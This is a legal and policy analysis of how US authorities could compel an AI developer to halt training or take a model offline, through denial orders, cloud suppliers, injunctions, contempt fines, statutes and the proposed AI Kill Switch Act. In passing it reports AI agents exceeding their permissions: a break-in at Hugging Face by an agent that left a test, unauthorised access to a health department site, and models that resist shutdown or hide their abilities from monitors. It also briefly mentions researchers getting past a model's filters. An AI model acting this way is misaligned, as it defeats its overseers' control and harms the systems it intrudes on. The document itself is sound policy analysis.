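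### Why a developer might keep going

The main reason to expect defiance is that a few weeks could be worth far more than the $15.2 million a day counted for lost lead. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a developer that automates it three weeks before its rivals might use the new system to widen its lead every week afterwards. In the export example, where fines total $3.74 billion, a company that gave the order an 80% chance of surviving would gain by disobeying if each day were worth more than about $150 million, counting only the fines. A company that expected to build the most valuable technology in history might well value a day that highly.

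Such a company might also convince itself that stopping was the dangerous choice. Sacks and others argue that a pause lets China catch up, and Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration after the September statements. Executives who sincerely thought that obeying would give an adversary a decisive advantage could persuade themselves that defying the order was justified.

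Firms might also doubt that the order was really about safety. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon, though the D.C. Circuit saw that dispute differently. When the June controls ended, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". A developer that saw the next order as a reprisal, or as a favour to a competitor, would feel less obliged to obey it and more confident of winning in court, though it could be wrong about both.

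These are good reasons to expect trouble, though more likely quiet evasion than open defiance. The company could stop the run named in the order and continue similar work under another name, or treat a large experiment as too small to count. It could also spend ten days deciding which jobs the order covers. Some of this would be honest disagreement about vague wording. It would still be risky under export controls, because the statute separately forbids evasion and false statements to Commerce. A company that has told the department it stopped must also correct that statement at once if that changes. The Defense Production Act's penalty section does not list such violations, so officials using that Act to halt training would need the order itself to define the forbidden work and require regular reports on it.

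## Making a firm stop when it refuses

Slow courts hurt a developer that obeys a halt order, but they hurt the government if the developer refuses. Officials can use some enforcement tools without a judge's approval, but most of those don't apply to a training run on the developer's own chips in the United States.

### Denial orders

The Commerce Department's quickest sanction is a temporary denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports. An assistant secretary can sign one without warning the company if the department's enforcement staff show it is needed to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and officials can renew it. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who belongs to the executive branch and has ten working days to make a recommendation. A more senior Commerce official then has five working days to decide. In June 2022 the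 department used such an order against three related companies in North Carolina, which it accused of sending technical drawings of satellite and rocket parts to China for 3D printing.

A denial order also stops other people from exporting to the company. In April 2018 Commerce imposed a seven-year denial order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for lying about an earlier sanctions case. ZTE relied on American chips, and 24 days after the order it announced that its main operations had ceased.

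A denial order would have much less force against an American developer, because selling it chips inside the United States is not an export. The order would cut off the developer's foreign customers and offices, which could cost it a great deal of money, but like other export controls it wouldn't stop American engineers from training a model in Texas. Even against a foreign firm, a denial order works only if the firm needs something it can't get elsewhere. The Russian airline Aeroflot, for example, kept flying after Commerce issued a denial order against it in April 2022.

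### The company that owns the chips

Officials would do better to go to the companies that run the firm's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and a cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes. The government could cut off a firm by using the Defense Production Act to direct the chips to other work. If the threat has a foreign element, it could instead order the cloud company to close the account under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Neither law requires a judge's approval first.

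A cloud company has less reason to resist than the developer. It can rent the chips to someone else, and both statutes protect firms that comply from being sued for breaking a contract. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic, had warned officials about Fable 5. But some suppliers might go to court because they own shares in the developer and would lose money if it fell behind.

This works poorly against Google or xAI, which own much of the hardware they train on. A developer with several suppliers could also move a saved checkpoint from one to another, so officials would have to reach all of them on the same day.

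### Suing or prosecuting the developer

If the developer owns its chips, the government will probably need a judge. The Defense Production Act provides for this most clearly in section 706, which lets the government ask a court to stop a violation. The injunction "shall be granted without bond" once the government shows that a violation has happened or is about to. The judge may still be able to refuse, because the Supreme Court held in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) that similar words in a wartime price-control law left the judge free to do so. Under the other two statutes, government lawyers could rely on the courts' general power to grant injunctions, which the Supreme Court allowed the government to invoke against a railway strike in 1895.

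The Justice Department could file the suit and ask for a TRO on the day the developer refused. The department would have to meet much the same test as a developer seeking relief, and the developer could raise every objection to the order's legality. So a developer that refuses may get its legal arguments heard sooner than one that obeys. If the developer has already sued and a judge has declined to block the order, the government still needs its own injunction, because the judge's ruling doesn't command the developer to comply.

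Criminal prosecution is slower, though it can start quickly. A magistrate judge can approve an arrest or a search within a day, based on an investigator's sworn statement. A felony charge under the export or emergency powers statutes then needs a grand jury, and a verdict may be a year or more away. Arresting a chief executive doesn't shut down the chips, but it might well persuade the remaining staff to do so. Agents with a warrant could also seize equipment as evidence, although a judge might be reluctant to let them take a whole data centre.

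The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Tool | Does it need a judge first? | Time until it takes effect | Effect on a training run in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary denial order | No | Hours or days | Little |
| Order to a cloud supplier | No | Hours, if the supplier obeys | Stops it if the chips are rented |
| Suit for an injunction | Yes | A day to a few weeks | Makes continuing contempt of court |
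| Criminal charges | Yes, for an arrest warrant; a felony also needs a grand jury | Days for an arrest, a year or more for a verdict | None directly, but staff may stop |

### Why a court order is harder to defy

A developer prosecuted for disobeying an agency's order can often defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid, but it usually loses that argument once a judge has issued an injunction requiring the same thing. Lawyers call this the collateral bar rule, and the best-known example comes from the civil rights movement.

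In April 1963 the city of Birmingham, Alabama, persuaded a state judge to forbid Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders from marching without a permit. The judge issued the injunction without hearing from them. They marched anyway, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced eight ministers to five days in jail and a $50 fine each for contempt. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) the Supreme Court upheld the sentences 5–4. It accepted that the permit law and the injunction raised serious constitutional questions, but held that the ministers should have asked a court to lift the injunction before disobeying it.

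One of the eight, Fred Shuttlesworth, had also been convicted under the permit law itself for the Good Friday march. In 1969 the Supreme Court threw out that conviction because the city had applied the law unconstitutionally. That was no defence to violating the judge's order, even though both convictions were for the same march.

The rule doesn't protect an injunction that is transparently invalid or one from a court that plainly had no jurisdiction. The Court in *Walker* also suggested that it might have ruled differently if the ministers had gone to court and met with delay. An AI developer could rarely use these exceptions. Its lawyers can reach an appeals court in hours, and an injunction enforcing a federal order on security grounds is unlikely to look transparently invalid, even if a higher court later reverses it.

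An injunction also binds more people, because Rule 65 extends it to the developer's officers, employees and lawyers, and to anyone who knowingly helps them break it. A cloud company that had received a copy could therefore violate the injunction itself by supplying computing power for the banned work.

### From contempt to compliance

A judge enforces an injunction only if someone complains. The government files a motion describing the violation, and the judge orders the developer to explain why it is not in contempt. At the hearing, the government has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If it succeeds, the judge can fine the developer for each day it continues, or jail an executive until the company obeys. These are penalties for civil contempt, which are meant to force compliance. Criminal contempt punishes past violations,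 and the accused gets most of the protections of a criminal trial.

The steps can follow each other quickly. In November 1946 the government was running most of the country's soft-coal mines, which it had seized in May. On November 18 a judge in Washington issued a TRO against a strike called by the United Mine Workers and its leader, John L. Lewis. The miners had walked out of every mine by the end of November 20, and the government began contempt proceedings the next day. On December 4 the judge fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000. Lewis sent the miners back on December 7, 19 days after the order. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt findings in March 1947 but made $2.8 million of the union's fine payable only if it failed to comply fully.

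Twitter gave in faster. In January 2023 a judge approved a search warrant for Donald Trump's account data, with a deadline of January 27. Twitter missed the deadline because it wanted the judge to rule first on an order forbidding it to tell Trump about the warrant. At a hearing on February 7, Judge Beryl Howell set a daily fine that would start at $50,000 and double every day. Twitter handed everything over on February 9 and paid $350,000.

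Doubling works because the fine eventually exceeds the commercial value of continuing in almost any case. In the invented example, continuing was worth $20 million a day to the developer. Howell's fine would exceed that on the tenth day, when it would reach $25.6 million and bring the total fines to about $51 million. A judge who knew what was at stake would presumably start with a much larger fine.

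Unlike Twitter and the miners, Apple disputed that it had disobeyed a court order, in its fight with the games company Epic over payments in iPhone apps. An injunction required Apple to let apps send customers to outside payment pages. Apple allowed this but charged up to 27% on those sales. Epic asked the court to hold Apple in contempt in March 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did so more than thirteen months later, on April 30, 2025, finding that Apple had deliberately defied the injunction. A developer that claimed to have stopped while continuing the work under another name could hope for a similar delay, though a judge who took the danger seriously would surely move faster than in a dispute about commissions.

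Large fines can also cause delay, because they may require a jury. A Virginia judge once fined the mine workers' union more than $64 million for hundreds of breaches of a detailed injunction during a strike. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the $52 million still in dispute was criminal punishment, which required a jury. To keep a fine civil, a judge would be wise to order something the developer can do at any moment to end it, such as switching off listed clusters and certifying that it has done so.

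The developer usually can't appeal a civil contempt finding separately while the case continues, but it can appeal the injunction and ask for a stay of both. If a higher court later overturns the injunction, the civil fines are generally canceled too, but a criminal contempt conviction generally stands. A developer confident of winning its appeal would therefore worry more about criminal contempt than about the daily fines, unless it couldn't afford to pay them in the meantime.

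### Florida tries to halt OpenAI

Florida has asked a judge to halt development instead of issuing a government order. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County.

The suit began as a case about ChatGPT's alleged harms to users and the public, not as an attempt to stop model development. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and defective design. It accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence and collected children's data. It asks for damages, fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent injunctions against misleading the public about ChatGPT's risks and collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The last count calls ChatGPT a public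 nuisance, an old legal category for things that harm a whole community, and asks the court to "halt the threat of future harm". Florida prosecutors were separately running a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 university shooting, according to a press release from the Attorney General.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which a defendant can do if it says the dispute belongs there. The state judge must then stop work on the case unless the federal court sends it back. By mid-July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida had tried to keep it in state court by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims, although it relied on a federal children's privacy law to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair. Florida asked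 for the case to be sent back and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous", "preposterous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

Florida won that argument. The federal court held that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that merely rest on a breach of federal law, Mealey's reported on September 10 in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The court also rejected the idea that federal law had displaced state law so completely that Florida's claims counted as federal. The suit had begun about a hundred days earlier, and deciding which court should hear it took roughly two months of that time. The federal government wouldn't face this delay, because it can sue in federal court from the start.

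On Monday, September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. The motion went far beyond the complaint. Florida wanted OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Florida also objected to the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

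Florida's motion cites incidents from the summer, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), the state's lawyers call OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". They also use the industry's own warnings against OpenAI, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

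OpenAI's public reply was mild. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Walker and Lotz noted that OpenAI had also just announced it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the pause made an emergency order unnecessary, and Florida could answer that OpenAI was free to end the pause at any time.

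The court does not appear to have held a hearing or ruled on the motion by early December. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks such cases, lists this one as "under deliberation" and records nothing after September 28. The motion had by then been waiting for more than two months, while the judges in the wind cases took between 11 and 27 days from the filing of a lawsuit. It may not have helped that Florida waited 119 days after suing before it asked for urgent relief. A judge could draw the same conclusion from that delay as Judge Frank did from xAI's in Minnesota, though the newest incidents are a fair excuse.

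Six months after Florida sued, no court order had stopped any work at OpenAI. The Commerce Department's letter shut down Fable 5 in less than five hours. For most of those six months nobody had asked for a halt, so Florida's case is a poor guide to how fast a determined court could act. It does illustrate the delay that can result when a judge must approve a halt before any work stops.

### Could a Florida judge stop work in California?

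An injunction binds a person or company rather than a place, so a judge with power over OpenAI can in principle tell it what to do anywhere. Florida claims its courts have that power because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. All the defendants are based in California, but a company that sells a product in Florida can usually be sued there over harm the product does in the state.

It is much less clear that this extends to unreleased models. A training run in Texas or an internal test in San Francisco hasn't yet affected anyone in Florida. The Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states, and OpenAI would surely cite that. Florida's best reply is that the incidents in its motion involved agents that crossed borders on their own, so an unreleased model in California could still harm people in Miami. That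 reply has some merit, but a cautious judge could avoid the problem by granting only the parts of the motion about Florida's minors and advertising.

A state injunction would also be awkward to enforce. A Florida judge could fine OpenAI and go after any property it has in the state. But states generally have to honour each other's final judgments, and a temporary injunction isn't final, so a California court might decline to enforce one from Florida. OpenAI would still have strong reasons to obey, including the collateral bar rule, which most states have in some form. A federal judge's injunction against OpenAI would apply nationwide and avoid most of these arguments.

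Florida's request also leaves open which third party would approve the guardrails and what standard the guardrails must meet. An order that didn't settle both would be hard to obey, and therefore hard to enforce.

### Telling whether training has stopped

All these penalties depend on someone noticing the violation. The simplest check is to make the developer's executives swear that training has stopped, since a false statement is itself a crime. The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand reports and inspect records and premises. The Biden administration used that power in October 2023 to require developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025. If a company refused to let inspectors in, officials would probably have to go back to a judge.

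A utility could tell from its meters if a whole site went idle, since a cluster of 100,000 recent chips draws something like 100 to 150 megawatts when busy. But a halt on training needn't make the site idle. The developer could lawfully use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and the meter might show nearly as much power as before. Power use can fluctuate differently during training, because chips that train together tend to pause together, but batteries or deliberate filler work can smooth out the fluctuations.

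Cloud companies' records would show who used which chips and for how long. These records are most useful when the cloud company has no stake in the developer. Staff would know more than usage data could show, and one engineer willing to report violations might be as useful as a team of inspectors.

Proof from inside the machines is harder to get. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of what it had trained. Such a system has to be in place before the crisis. An inspector who arrived on the first night could fingerprint the latest saved copy of the model, but that would only prove that this copy had not changed. The developer might be training another copy in a different building.

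A judge could appoint outside experts to monitor the firm. Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the government in the early 2000s set up a committee of three technical experts with access to its source code. That took months to arrange, which is too long for a halt meant to last weeks. The quickest credible check would probably be a crude one, such as switching off the named clusters entirely and monitoring their electricity meters.

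### Arguments about what counts as training

If the order were vague, a developer could quietly carry on without lying. "Training" can mean the main run that builds a model or the later stages in which engineers adjust a finished one. In much of that later work, the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so for long stretches the chips do the same thing as when they serve customers. Using one model to write training text for the next changes no weights, but it is plainly part of building the next model.

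Officials could set a numerical limit instead. The 2023 reporting rule applied to training runs that used more than 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 a day and take 29 days to reach that limit. If an order banned only new runs above it, a developer could train lawfully for four weeks and then dispute whether the next run was a new one.

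A ban on every change to any model's weights would be easier to police, but it would also forbid repairs such as the new filter for Fable 5. A sensible order would have to allow such repairs, and the company could then argue about what each exception covers.

In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not find civil contempt where there is "fair ground of doubt" about whether an order covered the conduct. Rule 65 also requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. If a developer could plausibly argue that its reinforcement-learning jobs weren't "training", the judge would probably clarify the order first and punish only later violations. Each round of clarification might take a few days to two weeks, and the chips would keep running in the meantime.

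The government could avoid most of this by drafting the injunction to require that specific clusters be shut down by a set hour, except for jobs on an agreed list. A judge might think that too broad, since an injunction isn't supposed to restrict more than it needs to. But it could be a reasonable temporary measure, and the developer, which knows what its jobs do, would have to ask for exceptions.

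## How a statute could shorten the delay

Many of these arguments arise because officials would rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. A law written for AI could settle some of them in advance. It could help with training runs, which existing statutes barely reach, and with the weeks of uncertainty over whether a halt will survive in court. It could do little to speed up the shutdown of a public model, since the June directive took Fable 5 offline in less than five hours under an export law.

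### What the drafters would have to decide

A developer's best argument against most halt orders would be that Congress never gave the agency this power, the same argument that defeated the vaccine-or-test rule. A statute that let a named official stop the training, running or release of specified models would remove most of that argument, and a judge would have less reason to block the order in the first few weeks.

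The drafters also have to choose a trigger, meaning what the official must find before acting. If the statute requires harm that has already happened, the finding is easier to prove, but the order may come too late. Requiring only a risk of harm would let officials act sooner but give developers more to dispute. A measurable trigger, such as a failed government test, would leave less room for argument.

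A clause setting the hour by which the work must stop would be more useful than one making orders binding on receipt, which would mostly confirm existing law.

Naming one court would prevent fights over transfers and conflicting rulings on the same order, but it wouldn't guarantee a fast decision. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's supply-chain case. Congress can give judges a deadline, but it then has to decide what happens if they miss it. Under a 1996 law on prison lawsuits, when a state asks a judge to end an injunction about prison conditions, the injunction stops applying after 30 days if the judge hasn't ruled, or after 90 if the judge extends the time. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Miller v. French* (2000), though it left open whether such a deadline could be too short to be fair. A halt statute could likewise make the order lapse if the court hasn't ruled by,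 say, day ten.

Congress could also forbid judges to suspend a halt before their final decision. This provision would protect the halt better than any other in the statute, but it would also be the hardest to defend. It would be easier to accept if each order expired after a short term unless officials renewed it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest thing to such a law is a bill, H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. They wanted the government to have a clear power because in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

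Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop a model from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, or shut the model down. The Secretary would not have to give the company notice or a hearing first, but would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then have to verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary.

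The Secretary could use the emergency power only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, meaning that a model has interfered with a shutdown, hidden its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system, pursued a goal its developer did not intend, or done something unintended that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. This power is narrower than one of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested when he said the bill would let the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

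Lieu's office said the bill addresses both the June shutdown and a July break-in at Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. But the bill might not have authorised an order in either case. In June, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters, which doesn't clearly match any of the four kinds of incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could reply that an escaped model is no longer in a test. However, the bill applies only to companies that offer the model to others, so it would still be hard to use against an unreleased one.

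A company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the model must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. If each model counts separately, the law would not cover a new one during its first months on sale. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. The department could avoid this by counting all of a company's large models together, or by changing the definition, which the bill lets it do by rule.

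Training has the same problem. The bill's list of possible orders doesn't mention it, though officials may order other "proportionate" action. A model still in training has no customers, so a developer would argue that the bill doesn't cover it at all.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. If officials learned of it only from that report, waiting for the report could take much longer than writing the order and shutting the model down. A separate bill from Moran would cut the reporting deadline to seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

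A company that objects to a halt would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have five days to answer, silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. It might do better to go straight to court, because the D.C. Circuit usually treats an order as not yet final while the same company is asking the agency to reconsider it. Asking for reconsideration could delay court review by a week. The bill sets no deadline for the court and does not limit its power to suspend the order. The order has no expiry date.

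The bill's fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. In the hypothetical calculation earlier, continuing development was worth exactly that much to the developer, so it would gain by disobeying unless it was certain to lose in court. The bill has no prison terms, which would probably deter executives more than a fine. But it lets the Attorney General sue, and a judge's injunction would be harder to defy than an order backed only by the fine.

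The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. In July, Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* called its chances of passing "far from clear".

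### Waiting periods and outright bans

A law can also slow development without anyone issuing an order. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has delayed its next training run. A company would know about a legal waiting period long before it applied, so it could challenge the rule in advance and the government would not need to hurry.

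Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, though he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Blocking training goes further than the power over dangerous deployments that his company, Anthropic, supported in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A block on training would be a halt order like any other. Amodei offers his plan as an early outline, and a bill based on it would still have to specify which court could review a block and how soon. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a similar draft that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

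The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, would halt far more. It would outlaw AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields, and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to file plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also provide for prison terms of up to 20 years and the supervised destruction of banned systems, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

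If Congress issued the halt by statute, the delay would come before the law passed. The length of the pause would be unpredictable because it would depend on how long it took to set up a department and write its rules. Unless the law specified a court, developers could sue in any suitable trial court as soon as the President signed it.

They would have a good argument that the bill is too vague. It also bans any system with a single "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors describe current models as able to do this, so the ban would cover AI that leading companies already have. A judge might block the ban for that reason, though a supporter might say that covering current AI is the point of the bill. Either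 way, officials should not make a company delete a model until the appeals are over, because a company that wins could restart a stored model but not a deleted one.

### TikTok: a named court and a fixed date

Congress has already passed one law that set a tight legal timetable for a technology company. In April 2024 it gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies could not distribute TikTok in the United States or keep it running there from January 19, 2025. Violators faced fines of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Only the D.C. Circuit could hear a challenge to the law.

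TikTok petitioned on May 7, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6. Congress had set no deadline for the ruling, but both sides had asked the court to rule by that day to leave the Supreme Court time to act. TikTok applied to the Justices on December 16. Two days later they agreed to hear the whole case. They held the argument on January 10 and upheld the law unanimously on January 17, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The case took 255 days and ended two days before the ban began.

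The companies took the date seriously. On the evening of January 18, TikTok stopped working for American users, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The next day Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, promised to delay the ban and said that companies would not be liable for keeping the app online. TikTok was back within hours. On January 20 he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores until February 13, when they had written assurances from the Attorney General, because they could have owed enormous fines if a later administration had reversed that decision.

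The TikTok statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified that a sale was well advanced. Trump did not certify this in January 2025, but he repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture including Oracle took over the American business in January 2026. By then TikTok had operated for about a year despite a ban that all nine Justices had upheld.

So a quick ruling achieves little if the President doesn't want to enforce the law. This is a serious problem for a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, which a reluctant President would have to carry out, but less so for an emergency order, which the administration itself chooses to issue.

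The timetable is useful even though 270 days is too long for a crisis. Suppose a law made a halt binding immediately, sent challenges to the D.C. Circuit and gave that court 14 days to rule. A developer that petitioned on day 2 would have a decision by day 16. If the developer went to the Supreme Court two days later and the Justices took 32 days, as they did with TikTok, the case would end on day 50. Under existing law, courts would probably need until some time between day 37 and day 59 just to decide whether the halt applied while the case continued.

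### Price controls: no relief until the end

Congress went much further in the Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942, which let a Price Administrator cap prices and rents to hold down wartime inflation. A seller who thought a price order unlawful had to obey it while protesting to the Administrator, who normally had 30 days to respond. If the protest failed, the seller could go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court staffed by existing federal judges. Only that court and, on appeal, the Supreme Court could set a price order aside, and the special court could not suspend an order while it heard the case. Even a seller who won had to wait 30 days for the ruling to take effect, or longer if the government went to the Supreme Court.

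Meat wholesalers in New Jersey asked an ordinary federal court anyway to stop the local federal prosecutor from charging them. In *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the court could not hear their case. The Constitution lets Congress decide whether to create lower federal courts at all, so Congress could also reserve these cases for one of them. The Justices did not decide whether the ban on temporary relief was constitutional.

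The Court upheld it the next year in *Yakus*, the case in which meat sellers could not defend themselves by challenging the price controls. It held 6–3 that Congress could make sellers bear the cost of obeying a possibly invalid order when the alternative was wartime inflation. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected that although Congress could keep a case out of a court, it could not make the court convict people while forbidding it to consider whether the rule they had broken was valid. Within months, Congress amended the Act to give defendants more chance to challenge a rule's validity in the special court.

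| | AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | TikTok law, 2024 | Price control law, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction starts | When the department orders it | On a fixed date, 270 days after signing | When the Administrator's order takes effect |
| Court | D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit | Emergency Court of Appeals |
| Can that court suspend it early? | Probably | Yes, but it refused | No |
| Deadline for the court's ruling | None | None | None |

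A halt statute copied from the 1942 Act would prevent almost every delay a developer could cause by suing, but it would be easier to challenge in court than the original. *Yakus* was a wartime case, and Justice Lewis Powell suggested in 1978 that it might not apply in peacetime. The 1942 Act also let sellers keep trading at the capped price, while a halt would stop a developer from using its model at all.

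Free speech may be a bigger problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor could hold up a film only briefly before a court ruled. In 1971 the Court read similar limits into a customs law on obscene material, giving officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to finish. Nobody knows whether judges would treat access to an AI model the same way. If they did, a law that kept a public model offline for months without any chance of relief would probably fail. Its rules for training runs would be more likely to survive, because the public isn't yet receiving anything from an unfinished model.

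### Bad orders would be faster too

The argument against such a statute is that it would speed up mistaken and vindictive orders as well as sound ones. The five wind farm orders of December 2025 were due to last 90 days, and judges blocked them after an average of 30. If Congress had barred temporary relief, the companies would have lost about 60 more days each to orders that judges thought were probably unlawful. Without Judge Lin's preliminary injunction, the President's directive against Anthropic would have lasted 181 days, until her final ruling, instead of 34. Courts still disagree about whether the government was punishing the company for its speech, which is a reason to let them review such orders early, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

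A developer that wins its case after six months gets its servers back but can't recover the lost time, and its customers lose time too. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could interrupt businesses that have no second model ready. Some of those users may be defending computer networks, as Anthropic's partners were with Mythos 5.

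A strong emergency power can also do harm when no one uses it. Officials who could shut down a company's main product overnight, with no judge able to intervene, could privately ask the company for almost anything. A clear statute would give them more bargaining power than the June directive did, and courts would rarely review the concessions they won, because a company that gave in would have no order to challenge.

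Delay is still risky. The argument for speed is strongest for public access and the release of model weights, because nobody can undo the harm. It is much weaker for a training run that officials can inspect.

### Expiry, quick review and compensation

Supporters of a fast power can reply that the statute could limit the damage from a mistaken order. The simplest protection is to have a halt expire after 14 days unless officials renew it, which would limit an unrenewed mistake to two weeks. But officials could just as easily renew a mistaken order. It would be safer to let them impose the first 14 days alone and require a court's approval for any more. Court delay would then end the halt instead of prolonging it, so government lawyers would press for an early hearing. A real threat could outlast the 14 days while a judge was still reading classified evidence, so the law would need to allow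 one short extension.

Aviation law provides for quick review of emergency orders. When the Federal Aviation Administration immediately suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate, citing an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review that claim. The Board must rule within five days. If it finds no emergency, the suspension stops while the appeal continues, and the Board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days.

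The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same 48-hour and five-day limits, but it sends the request for review back to the department that issued the order. Sending it to a judge or an independent board instead wouldn't delay the halt, which would stay in force for those five days. It's less certain that the review would be any good. The Safety Board has decades of experience with aircraft, while a judge with five days and a secret file about an AI model may simply trust the officials, although the judges in the wind cases managed without being experts on radar.

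The least convincing reply is for Congress to promise compensation when a court finds an order unlawful. On the invented figures used earlier, a 14-day halt would cost a developer $67 million in idle chips, or $280 million if its shrinking lead is included, and the government and the developer would argue for years about what the lead was worth. The promise could also backfire, because a developer with a right to payment would find it harder to show irreparable harm and get a bad order blocked. Compensation would not make officials much more careful unless the money came out of their own agency's budget.
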